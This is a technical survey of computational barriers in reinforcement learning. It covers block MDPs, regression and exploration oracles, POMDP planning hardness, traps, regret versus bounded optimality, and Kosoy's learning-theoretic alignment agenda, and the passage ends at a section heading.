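Supervised learning often works well in practice, but Golowich and colleagues show that assuming it does is not always enough to build a fast reinforcement learner. They use *block MDPs*, in which the agent sees a rich observation, such as a camera image, that comes from one of a small number of hidden states. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so some *decoder* maps observations to states. The learner is given only a class $\Phi$ that contains this decoder. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial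 in $\log|\Phi|$ and the size of the hidden MDP, but without further assumptions the known algorithms take time polynomial in $|\Phi|$ itself.

The matching prediction problem is *regression*. The learner sees observations with yes-or-no labels whose probabilities depend only on the hidden state, and must predict these probabilities for new observations. Exploration here means finding a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible.

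Golowich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step environment. The hidden state is a random bit $b$. The observation consists of a random string $u$, a bit equal to a secret parity of $u$ plus noise plus $b$, and an encrypted copy of $b$. (All sums are modulo 2, and the encrypted copy lets someone with the key decode the observation.) The agent chooses $a = 0$ or $1$, and the next hidden state is $b + a$. To reach state 0 reliably, the agent must choose $a = b$, so it has to work out $b$.

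Suppose the noise bit is 1 with probability $½ - \delta$. In regression, the learner has labels that agree with $b$ with probability $½ + \epsilon$. Adding the label to the noisy bit cancels $b$ and leaves a problem of learning parity with noise, with an error rate of $½ - 2\delta\epsilon$. An explorer has no labels, but it can cancel $b$ by adding two observations from the same episode. Because this combines two very noisy bits, the error rate is $½ - 2\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error rates are 0.4998 for regression and 0.499998 for exploration.

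Golowich and colleagues assume that as the error rate approaches ½, the time needed to learn parities grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$. For a suitable $\delta$, exploration is then harder than regression. In two-step episodes, however, random actions already reach each hidden state half the time, which counts as good exploration by the usual standard. Their main theorem therefore uses longer episodes, in which random actions explore badly. For any constant $C$, they construct block MDPs in which exploration takes at least $(HAS \log|\Phi|)^C$ times as long as regression, where $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ the number of hidden states. This factor is polynomial, but its degree can be arbitrarily high.

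Reinforcement learning can be exponentially hard even when the time spent on regression isn't counted. Golowich and colleagues assume that *pseudorandom permutations*, which are like pseudorandom functions but invertible, exist and take nearly exponential time to break. Under this assumption, they construct block MDPs whose optimal policies have short descriptions, but in which every learner with a regression oracle needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error. The result applies to ordinary reward maximization as well as exploration.

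The oracle is no help to the learner, which has no useful labels to give it. The learner could, for example, label each observation with the action that preceded it, 0 or 1, and let the oracle learn to predict the label. But in these environments every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states. The two-step example has this property, since $b + a$ is a fair coin toss whichever $a$ the agent chooses in advance. The labels are then unrelated to the hidden state, and the oracle can only return a constant.

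Regression is enough in some easier cases. In one-step episodes, random actions explore everything. With deterministic transitions, different action sequences lead to different hidden states, so the labels are informative. Regression is also enough if the learner starts with data that cover all the states. Hussing and colleagues' MaxIteration likewise needs only a regression oracle, because it competes with policies it is given.

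### The value of resets

A learner could still be fast with a somewhat stronger oracle. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) identifies *two-context regression* as the weakest such oracle for exploring block MDPs in ordinary episodes. Each regression example contains two observations, and the label's probability depends on both of their hidden states.

The learner collects pairs of consecutive observations, along with the action the agent took between them, and labels them "real". It makes "fake" pairs by replacing the second observation with one from another episode. An oracle that can predict the label has in effect learned how likely each transition is. The learner then groups observations that are likely to follow the same earlier observations and actions, and trains a policy to reach each group. It does this one time step at a time, moving forward through the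 episode.

Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, that any efficient explorer can solve two-context regression. Given two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ with label $y$, they simulate an environment that first shows the agent $x_1$. The agent's action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1 - (a - y)^2$ the environment then shows $x_2$, and otherwise it shows a blank. A policy that tries to reach a particular hidden state in the second step must therefore guess $y$ as accurately as possible for the pairs that end in that state. The explorer returns such a policy for every hidden state, and ordinary regression on $x_2$ determines which one to use. (The proof needs a mild condition on the class of decoders, namely that two special states are always recognizable.)

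Ordinary regression is enough for efficient exploration if the learner can return to any observation it has already seen. The learner saves some observations, repeatedly returns to a random one, and takes a random action. For each saved observation and action, it trains a predictor to tell whether a new observation came from that pair. Since the saved observation is fixed, the answer depends only on the new observation's hidden state. Golowich and colleagues' result rules out an efficient explorer that uses only a regression oracle in ordinary episodes, so resets can reduce computation as well as the data needed.

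These reductions show what is possible in polynomial time, but they are far from practical. For 10 steps, 10 hidden states and a final error of 0.1, the error tolerance in the algorithm with resets is below $10^{-48}$.

The approach also doesn't extend easily beyond block MDPs. These are a special case of *low-rank MDPs*, in which the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ after action $a$ is a sum of $d$ terms, each the product of a number that depends on $x$ and $a$ and a number that depends on $x'$. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression oracle is not enough for exploring low-rank MDPs, even with resets. The difficulty has the same source as Tiegel's result on halfspaces.

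### Optimal policies with no short description

In all these examples, a good policy is easy to write down but hard to find. When observations don't determine the hidden state, there may be no good policy that anyone could write down. The standard model of this case is a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), in which the best action can depend on the entire history of observations and actions. With two possible observations per step, there are $2^{100}$ observation sequences of length 100, and a table listing an action for each would not fit on any computer.

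Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that optimal planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions only provide information and never change the hidden state.

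Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi later proved that, unless the exponential time hierarchy collapses, there are POMDPs in which even an approximately optimal policy has no polynomial-size description. *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?*, by Moitra, presents this theorem. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that theorists expect to keep growing. If it collapsed, all the classes from some level on would be the same.

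A simpler argument shows that if exactly optimal policies always had short descriptions, planning would be easier than theorists expect. For some planning tasks, deciding whether any policy never fails is PSPACE-complete. If a short policy existed whenever the answer was yes, one could guess its description, and a single failing run would be enough to refute a wrong guess. This would put the problem in the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, but theorists expect many PSPACE problems to lie outside that level.

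The best polynomial-time policy of polynomial size can therefore earn much less reward than the optimal policy in these POMDPs, and so can a learner with no regret against such policies. By the standard of bounded optimality, this shortfall isn't a flaw in the learner, since no agent program of reasonable size implements the optimal policy. But a regret bound against efficient policies doesn't establish how much reward those policies earn.

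In the hard POMDPs, the observations reveal nothing about the hidden state. Planning is easier if the POMDP is *observable*, meaning that clearly different distributions over hidden states always lead to clearly different distributions over observations. An agent that starts with wrong beliefs about the hidden state and updates them on what it sees will then soon agree with one that started with the right beliefs, so it can plan well from a short window of recent actions and observations. With two actions, two observations and a window of 10 steps, there are about a million windows, compared with $4^{100}$ histories of 100 steps.

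Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi use this to plan and learn in *quasi-polynomial* time, where the exponent grows roughly logarithmically with the size of the problem. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, planning in polynomial time is impossible, even if the agent sees the exact state with some fixed probability at each step. Moitra also questions the assumption that real-world problems have good policies with short descriptions.

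### Bayesian planning with traps

An agent faces a similar planning problem when the identity of its environment is hidden. A *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior beliefs about the environment. Unlike a regret bound, this standard still makes sense when some mistakes are irreversible.

Without traps, an agent can approach Bayes-optimality by *posterior sampling*, in which it repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. If the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, this takes polynomial time and is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. With traps it fails, because an agent that keeps acting on random guesses will eventually fall into almost any trap. Kosoy asked in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* whether another efficient algorithm could do better. An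 answer to the post showed that the problem is NP-hard even when every environment is deterministic, and that a fast planner's error must be at least on the order of 1/*N* for *N* hypotheses.

The following construction shows how such a bound arises. Given a logic formula with $v$ variables and $m$ clauses, the agent considers $m$ environments equally likely, one for each clause. In step $j$, the agent sets variable $j$ to true or false. If this satisfies the clause of the actual environment, the agent moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If the clause is still unsatisfied after all $v$ variables are set, the agent enters a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever.

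Until the agent reaches the good state, it sees the same sequence of states in every environment. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to an assignment of the variables, and its long-run expected reward per step is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimum is 1. An assignment that violates a clause yields at most $1 - 1/m$, so a planner with an error below $1/m$ would find a satisfying assignment.

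The same construction, combined with a theorem of Håstad's, gives a bound that doesn't shrink as the number of hypotheses grows. If every clause has three different variables, setting the variables by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses. So unless P = NP, a fast planner cannot guarantee noticeably more than 0.875 per step when the optimum is 1.

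The trap makes this problem hard. If the last state led back to the start instead, the agent could set every variable to true on its first attempt and to false on its second. Every clause contains a variable that one of these attempts sets correctly, so the agent would lose at most $2v$ steps.

Exact planning is also possible when there are only a few hypotheses. In deterministic environments, the agent's situation consists of its current state and the set of hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out. With 100 states and 10 hypotheses, there are at most 102,400 situations, and a computer can work backwards through them all. With 100 hypotheses, the maximum is about $10^{32}$. Brunskill argues in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that efficient exact planning is possible in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds. In Brunskill's experiments, the Bayes-optimal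 policy did substantially better than a leading algorithm with a PAC guarantee. Planning is also easier when the possible environments are easy to tell apart. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for problems in which each episode takes place in an MDP drawn from a mixture, provided the MDPs differ enough under the optimal policy.

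### Starting from a language model

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from pre-training. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much computation this can save. In their setting, a *base policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answers each prompt $x$ with a random response $y$, and the learner can pay for a reward score between 0 and $R_{\max}$ for any response. The aim is a policy with a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. A parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy by this measure. The quality of the base policy is its *coverage coefficient*,

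$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy always gives a certain proof and the base policy finds it once in a million attempts, $C$ is a million.

Foster and colleagues assume that the optimal policy has a simple form, in which a weighted sum of $d$ known features determines how much more or less likely each response becomes. An earlier algorithm, XPO, then needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ reward scores to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, whatever the coverage. With 10 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 10,000 scores before constants. The computing time does depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling must, in the worst case, draw on the order of

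$$\min\big(C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

samples. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base policy. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it is about 485 million. This bound counts samples, so it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, *SpannerSampling*, needs few reward scores and runs in time polynomial in $C$. It uses extra computation to sample from the base policy and narrow down which responses are worth exploring. They also show that changing only the training objective cannot achieve this. An algorithm that explores only with policies of the simple form and returns one cannot both use little data and run in polynomial time, even when coverage is good.

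Exploring in smaller steps can help much more. Suppose a good response consists of 100 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and the base policy gives each correct token probability ½. It produces the whole response with probability $2^{-100}$, but the coverage coefficient for a single token is only 2. Under further assumptions about the value function, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on coverage per token instead of per response. The algorithm has to return to partial responses and continue them differently, which is easy with text.

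Hedge gives all 100-bit programs the same starting weight, whereas a good base policy starts with much more weight on useful behaviour. The bound then depends on how large that weight is, and the theorem does not account for the resources pre-training uses to produce it.

### A checklist for proposed guarantees

The following checks help to find out whether a proposed guarantee runs into one of these barriers.

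1. Look at what the theorem counts. If it counts only samples or episodes, find the step in which the learner chooses the best policy or model that fits its data. This step may require a search through the whole class.
2. Try to build the logic puzzle inside the class of environments. If an environment whose states are assignments satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, a polynomial-time learner would imply NP = RP. Dong and colleagues' Q-learning agent avoids this because its bound grows with the number of situational states, and the puzzle has more than $2^v$ states.
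3. If the learner uses an oracle, write down an actual dataset that it could submit early in training, including the labels. If all fixed action sequences lead to the same hidden states equally often, labels based on those actions tell the oracle nothing.
4. Check whether the learner must return to earlier states, and whether the real agent could do so.
5. Estimate how much reward the best policy in the comparison class would earn. If important facts stay hidden and observations say little about them, even the best efficient policy may do badly.
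6. If mistakes can be irreversible, count the environments that the agent must plan for at once. Exact planning may be feasible for ten deterministic environments, but for hundreds the theorem needs an assumption that excludes the clause construction.
7. If the learner starts from a trained model, sample from the model before training. If a million responses to a prompt contain no good one, a learner that depends on sampling whole responses will probably need more than a million samples for that prompt.

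## Judging whether low regret shows bounded optimality

Suppose a learner has low regret against a comparison class $C$, and we want to conclude that it is nearly bounded-optimal on a machine $M$. If the designer's utility is the total reward, the conclusion follows from four conditions:

1. $C$ contains every policy that some program on $M$ implements.
2. The learner itself runs on $M$.
3. The regret is small over the agent's whole working life, including the time it spends learning.
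4. The regret is policy regret, so each comparison policy gets credit for the situations it would have created.

To prove this, let $p$ be the bounded-optimal program, and suppose the learner's regret is at most $R$ in every environment. Since $p$ implements a policy in $C$, the learner's reward is at least $p$'s reward minus $R$ in each environment, and therefore also on average over the designer's distribution of environments. $M$ can run the learner, so the learner is a program for $M$ that scores within $R$ of the best one.

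### When a condition fails

If $C$ leaves out some of $M$'s programs, the learner may match everything in $C$ and still do far worse than the best program. Ghugare and colleagues show that even a slightly larger time budget can make a policy far better. If $C$ contains all of $M$'s programs and also policies that $M$ cannot run, the inference from low regret to bounded optimality still works. But the regret includes reward that no program on $M$ could earn, so a low bound is harder to prove and may be impossible.

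It can also be unclear what $M$ is. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) points out that an explicit limit on the information an agent can hold is hard to measure and enforce outside simple cases. The paper instead treats the agent as part of a larger computation that simulates it, so the agent's limits follow from its place in the world. One would still have to work out which policies such an agent can implement before choosing $C$.

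The length of the agent's working life matters because bounded optimality counts reward from the first step. Hedge's regret bound against $2^{100}$ programs is 0.6% per round over a million rounds, but 6% over 10,000 rounds and 59% over 100. These figures depend on how much the agent has experienced, so a faster machine doesn't change them. Russell and Subramanian add that a learning agent whose program is too small for its environment may never settle into a stable configuration. Such an agent would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. In that case, regret over each short stretch matters more than long-run regret.

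Low ordinary regret is not enough to show bounded optimality if actions have lasting effects, as in the café example. Russell and Subramanian warned in 1995 that an agent's learning may change the episodes it later faces, and that little was known about learning in such cases.

### A compute ledger

The remaining condition is that the learner fits on $M$. Regret measures reward, not computation, so two agents with the same regret on a fast machine can perform very differently on a slower one. In an example from Sunehag, two systems take the same time per attempt at a task, but one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the other in 40%. The first needs 22 attempts to be 90% reliable, and the second needs 5. On a machine with time for ten attempts, the first succeeds 65% of the time and the second 99%.

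A learner that simulates $N$ comparison policies, each using $c$ operations per step, needs about $Nc$ operations per step. If each policy uses all of $M$, the learner needs a machine about $N$ times faster. On $M$ itself, it can compete only with policies that each use at most about $1/N$ of $M$'s operations. If $M$ performs $10^{12}$ operations per step, Hedge can run all $2^{20}$ programs of 20 bits, but each gets slightly less than a million operations. The guarantee then covers only very short programs that use about a millionth of $M$'s operations.

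Asymptotic bounded optimality allows a faster machine, but the speed-up $k$ must be the same for all problem sizes $n$. Whether a learner can meet this requirement depends on how $N$ grows:

- If $N$ stays at $2^{20}$, a speed-up of about a million is enough at every size.
- If $N = n^2$, the learner still runs in polynomial time, but it needs a speed-up of a million at $n = 1{,}000$ and of 100 million at $n = 10{,}000$. No constant $k$ is large enough.
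- If $N = 2^n$, as when larger problems need proportionally longer programs, the learner is no longer even polynomial.

Even with a constant $N$, the learner meets the definition only approximately, because a regret bound allows a shortfall of up to $R$ where the definition requires a score at least as high as every rival's.

Russell and Subramanian do obtain a small constant for a different problem, in which the designer knows a good program for each deadline but not which deadline will apply. Their *universal program* runs the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another. For a deadline of $t$, it must finish the first program designed for a deadline of at least $t$. That program takes less than $2t$, and all the earlier ones together take less than another $2t$, so a machine four times faster finishes in time, whatever the deadline. The factor is small because each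 program takes twice as long as the one before, so the last takes about half of the total time. A learner that doesn't know which of $N$ equally slow programs is good can't use this doubling.

### Trading speed for time

A learner can run fewer policies per step if it has longer to learn. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, give an algorithm that consults only $m$ of $N$ experts in each round and has regret of order

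$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{m}\, T \ln N}.$$

With $N = 2^{20}$ experts, reaching an average regret of 1% takes about 140,000 rounds if the algorithm consults every expert in each round, and about 145 million if it consults 1,000 per round, ignoring constant factors. The total number of consultations is about 145 billion either way. Consulting fewer experts per round spreads the same work over more rounds, which helps only if the agent runs for long enough.

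This tradeoff is unavoidable in the worst case. *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* (2018) proves that a learner that sees two experts' losses per round can have regret of at least $0.02\sqrt{NT}$. Reaching an average regret of 1% in the worst case therefore takes at least $4N$ rounds, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$ for all 100-bit programs. If the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes, consulting more experts helps even less at first. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (Kale, 2013) proves a bound of about $\sqrt{\min(K, m)\, N T / m}$ for $K$ actions and $m$ experts consulted per round. With ten actions, this bound is the same for ten experts as for one and improves only beyond ten.

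The learner's memory must fit on $M$ too, but Hedge stores a weight for every policy. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a learner with memory $S$ whose regret against $N$ experts is about $\sqrt{NT/S}$, up to log factors, if the losses don't react to its choices. It keeps a small pool of experts, regularly adds random new ones, and drops those that the rest of the pool makes redundant. It tests for redundancy by comparing an expert's loss with that of a hypothetical learner that follows the best member of the pool in each stretch of time. With a million experts and a memory of 1,000, reaching an average regret of 1% takes on the order of ten million rounds, and no learner with that much memory can do much better.

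Peng and Rubinstein prove that if the losses can depend on which of $N$ experts the learner followed earlier, the learner needs a memory of about $\sqrt{N}$ for its average regret to vanish, and that this much is enough. For $2^{100}$ experts, this is about $10^{15}$. The lower bound holds even if the learner has unlimited memory within each round, as long as the memory it carries between rounds is limited.

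### When the environment does not wait

Most regret bounds assume that the environment pauses while the learner computes, but a machine in Russell and Subramanian's sense has to act on time. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) divides a real-time agent's regret into parts that come from learning, inaction and delay.

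Suppose a learner makes one oracle call per decision, and each call takes 100 steps of the environment. If it works on one decision at a time, a default action fills the other 99 steps. In the worst case the default is always bad, so the regret from those steps grows linearly in $T$, however much the learner learns. An "oracle-efficient" learner can therefore have linear regret on a real machine even if its regret is sublinear when oracle calls are assumed to take no time.

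Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction by running 100 processes that start one step apart, so that one of them finishes at every step. The number of processes grows in proportion to the computing time, so a slower learner needs more hardware. They used this method to train much larger models on real-time versions of Pokémon and Tetris than earlier approaches allowed. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the layers of a single network in parallel, which makes the regret from inaction independent of the number of layers.

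Delay remains, because each action responds to an observation 100 steps old. Riemer and colleagues prove that the resulting loss per decision can be of the order $1 - q^d$, where $d$ is the delay in steps. The environment's predictability is measured by $q$, the probability of the most likely next state, minimized over all states and actions. With $q = 0.99$, the expression is about 0.10 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.63 for a delay of 100. In a deterministic environment, $q = 1$ and delay causes no loss.

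### High regret in a bounded-optimal program

Bounded optimality does not guarantee low regret in every environment. A bounded-optimal program has the highest average score over a distribution of environments, but it may do badly in some of them. Suppose an agent runs for 5,000 steps. A familiar routine earns ½ per step in every environment. An unfamiliar one earns nothing in environment A, which has a probability of 99%, and 1 per step in environment B, which has a probability of 1%. Because rewards are noisy, the agent must use the unfamiliar routine for 100 steps to find out which environment it is in.

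Running this test lowers the score by 50 in A and raises it by 2,500 in B, so it lowers the average score by $0.99 \times 50 - 0.01 \times 2{,}500 = 24.5$. The bounded-optimal program therefore never runs it, and has a regret of 2,500 in B, half of what the best policy earns there. An agent that runs the test has a regret of at most 50 in either environment but a lower average score. If the working life were 10,000 steps, the test would be just barely worthwhile.

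In general, write $V(\pi, E)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, and $V(L)$ for the learner's average over all environments. The learner's expected regret then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\max_{\pi \in C} V(\pi, E)\Big] - \max_{\pi \in C} \mathbb{E}_E\big[V(\pi, E)\big]}_{\text{value of knowing the environment}} \; + \; \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in C} \mathbb{E}_E\big[V(\pi, E)\big] - V(L)}_{\text{shortfall from bounded optimality}}$$

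The second part measures bounded optimality if $C$ consists of the policies that $M$ can implement. In the example, knowing the environment is worth 25 on average. The bounded-optimal program has an expected regret of exactly 25, and the agent that runs the test has 49.5, of which 24.5 is shortfall. In the hidden-key prediction problem, nearly all of the regret comes from not knowing the key. Separating the two parts requires the score of the best program that doesn't know the environment, and that score is as hard to find as the bounded optimum.

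A bounded-optimal program may also contain knowledge that no learner could acquire in time. A chess endgame table, for example, takes far more computation to build than to use. Sunehag defines the *acquisition depth* of a capability as the least work needed to reach a state that has it from a given starting point, with a limit on how much help the system may receive as input. Bounded optimality does not count this work, so the best program contains the table if it fits into memory.

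Another of Sunehag's examples shows how much stored knowledge can shorten a search. An agent is given a checking program that accepts exactly one string of $n$ bits, and it has to find that string. Trying every string in order takes up to $2^n$ tests, and each bit the agent already knows halves that number. For $n = 60$, an agent that knows nothing may need about $10^{18}$ tests, while one that knows 40 of the bits needs at most about a million. The checking program completely determines the answer, so more data would not help the slower agent.

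### Optimizing programs or building learners

Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should optimize over programs because programs are what designers control. A proof that a design is bounded-optimal applies to the behaviour of a real machine, including its delays, whereas a theorem about an ideal agent may have little bearing on any machine. They doubt that designs that are optimal with unlimited time are good starting points for bounded ones. Optimizing over programs can also change which behaviour counts as rational. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium for unbounded players. But Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

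Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality only moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The designer has to find the best program, which is usually too hard, and faces the same paradoxes as the agent if the environment predicts the choice of program. They say the ideal would be a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of a particular computer's time on any given problem, but "such a theory cannot exist". They can construct a general learner that meets their own criterion, but they accept that it behaves reasonably only in the limit.

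Part of this disagreement is about when the search for a good program takes place. A designer with a simulator can test programs before deployment. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 88,000 test episodes for each of $2^{20}$ programs, or about 92 billion in total, are enough to estimate all their scores to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The program with the highest estimate is then within 0.02 of the best one. It runs on $M$ without any speed-up, whereas a learner that simulates the same programs on the job must spend computation on them at every step. Each program is also tested in the situations that its own actions create, so the comparison handles lasting effects correctly.

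This method depends on test episodes that resemble the agent's future work. Sunehag describes a search with the same limitation. It runs every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of training tasks, alternating each routine with an exhaustive search so that every run finishes. The selected routine needs no more total work on those tasks than any other candidate, but it may save no work on later tasks.

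Optimizing programs is therefore the better approach when the designer can sample the relevant environments and there are few candidates. Otherwise, a learner still has a guarantee, though it may take effect too late to be useful. In practice the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in finding good designs, and they expected research to concentrate on convergence to the optimum rather than the optimum itself.

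### The strongest conclusion from each type of bound

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes bounded rationality as a theoretical basis for AI agents and mentions regret bounds as one way to make their correctness precise. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, which means looking for a solution that is good enough rather than the best. How good an agent must be to satisfy a regret bound depends on the type of bound:

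| Type of bound | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Program-by-program regret | The learner eventually matches each program in the class, but possibly long after the end of any realistic working life. |
| Class-wide ordinary regret | The learner nearly matches the best policy in the situations that the learner's own actions produced. |
| Class-wide policy regret, learner on a machine $k$ times faster | The learner on the faster machine scores within the regret of the best program in the class on the original machine. |
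| Class-wide policy regret, learner on $M$ itself, all of $M$'s programs in the class | The learner is bounded-optimal on $M$ up to the regret. |
| Oracle-efficient regret | The same as for the matching bound above, if the machine can answer each oracle call accurately and on time. |
| Average regret against the true source of the data | The learner predicts nearly as well as any predictor, including those with unlimited computing time. |

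The last conclusion is stronger than bounded optimality, though it applies only to prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that a bound that holds for every sequence of observations has to allow for comparison predictors that happen to contain information about that sequence. But if a comparison predictor is the process that generates the data, no predictor can do better on average, so low average regret against it means low average regret against every predictor. This requires the true process to be in the comparison class. The paper argues that a framing with this requirement is philosophically and practically weak for general online learning.

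In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych and colleagues make a related assumption plausible by supposing that nature is computationally limited. A process that runs within a given polynomial time generates the inputs, and a fixed rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ determines the labels. A single algorithm with an optimization oracle then has sublinear regret for every such process. It samples histories from a universal simulator, a distribution that gives some weight to every process within the time limit.

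The learner needs more computing time than the process it predicts, whereas an agent in a world bigger than itself has less computing time than that world. The bound on regret per round also shrinks very slowly. If the learner draws $T^2$ sample histories and the process has a description of $K$ bits, the largest term in the bound on total regret over $T$ rounds is roughly $K T / \log_2 T$. For a 100-bit process, this term falls to 0.01 per round only when $T$ is about $2^{10{,}000}$.

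## What the learning-theoretic alignment agenda needs from a regret bound

The goal of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a learner that provably comes close to the best achievable reward in every environment of a large class. This is more demanding than bounded optimality, which concerns average performance.

### Guarantees for each environment

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons to want a guarantee for each environment. An agent acts in only one universe, and a high average over many possible universes doesn't explain why it should do well in that one. A guarantee for each environment also gives a definition of learning, in which an agent learns which hypothesis is true when its behaviour converges to the best behaviour for that hypothesis. The speed of convergence shows how much data the agent needs, which matters if an AI must learn what people value from limited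 evidence. Finally, natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and run away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that extends across many environments.

The agenda also depends on the argument that a proof makes assumptions explicit. Suppose a theorem states that a learner's regret is at most $R$ if the environment belongs to a certain class, no mistake is irreversible, and the reward measures what the user wants. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt one of these assumptions, and can investigate it. Without a theorem, confidence in the design depends on a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption.

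Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a security proof does not protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password. Checking the assumptions may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. Kosoy doesn't think experiments can replace the theory, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether a result will carry over to a larger system or a new domain.

### A frugal universal prior

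For such a theorem, the agent needs a class of hypotheses about its environment and a starting weight for each. Kosoy calls the combination she is looking for a *frugal universal prior* and lists four requirements:

1. Hypotheses with simpler descriptions have more weight.
2. The class is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, one can feasibly find a nearly optimal policy, for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
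4. If no mistake is irreversible, some learner has a good regret bound and runs in time polynomial in the length of the history.

AIXI's prior meets the first two requirements, and some classes of MDPs with few states meet the last two, but it is hard to meet all four at once.

Known hardness results imply that the class can't contain every environment that a fast program can simulate, because simulating a POMDP is easy but planning in one is PSPACE-hard. Kosoy suspects that the fourth requirement is strictly stronger than the third. The hidden-key prediction problem supports this, because the best policy is easy to find from a description that includes the key, but the cryptographic barrier rules out a good regret bound for any fast learner.

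A rich hypothesis class would still seem to need ciphers. It may be possible to avoid this by omitting the keys and including the hypothesis that encrypted messages are random bits, but then the class no longer contains the true environment.

Another obstacle is that regret bounds for general MDPs grow with the number of states, and a hundred objects with ten possible states each have $10^{100}$ joint states. Kosoy therefore wants a language that builds large environments from simple parts. One candidate, *compositional polytope-MDPs*, has one operation that combines processes that don't interact and another that arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. An algorithm can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length, which satisfies the third requirement. In 2023, Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this language as future work.

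Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning already works as a learning algorithm for a frugal universal prior. She gives this direction lower priority because many academics already study it and because a breakthrough could accelerate AI capabilities. In an undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she lists compositional learning theory as a main focus and expects it to explain exponential savings in data and computation.

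### The password game

Even without traps or limits on computing time, a natural form of regret bound for simple environments is impossible. One might hope for a bound such as

$$\text{Reg}_T \leq K^a D^b\, T^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is the length of the environment's shortest description and $D$ is its *diameter*, the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another. The constants $a$, $b$ and $\alpha > 0$ would be the same for all environments. This looks reasonable because $K$ measures how much the agent has to learn, and in some bandit problems regret does grow only as the square root of the missing information.

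Kosoy's counterexample is a combination lock in the form of a terminal with an $n$-bit password. The agent types one bit per step. After $n$ bits, a wrong password returns it to the start, and the right one takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. All other states give no reward. Describing this environment takes $n$ bits for the password and a fixed number for the rules. The diameter is less than $2n$, since a policy that knows the password needs at most $n-1$ steps to finish a wrong attempt and $n$ steps to type the right one.

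With $n = 40$ and $T = 2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion steps, a learner has time for about 27 billion attempts, which cover only 2.5% of the passwords. If the password is random, the learner's expected regret is at least about 97% of $T$. If the rules take 200 bits, a bound of $K \cdot D \cdot \sqrt{T}$ would limit regret to about 2% of $T$. Larger constants $a$ and $b$ only make the contradiction appear at longer passwords, because at $T = 2^n$ the regret grows as $2^n$, while the bound grows only as a polynomial in $n$ times $2^{(1-\alpha)n}$.

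One could exclude such environments by assuming that random actions reach every state reasonably often. Kosoy cites work by Ronca and De Giacomo that makes this assumption, but considers it too restrictive.

### Treating the password as random

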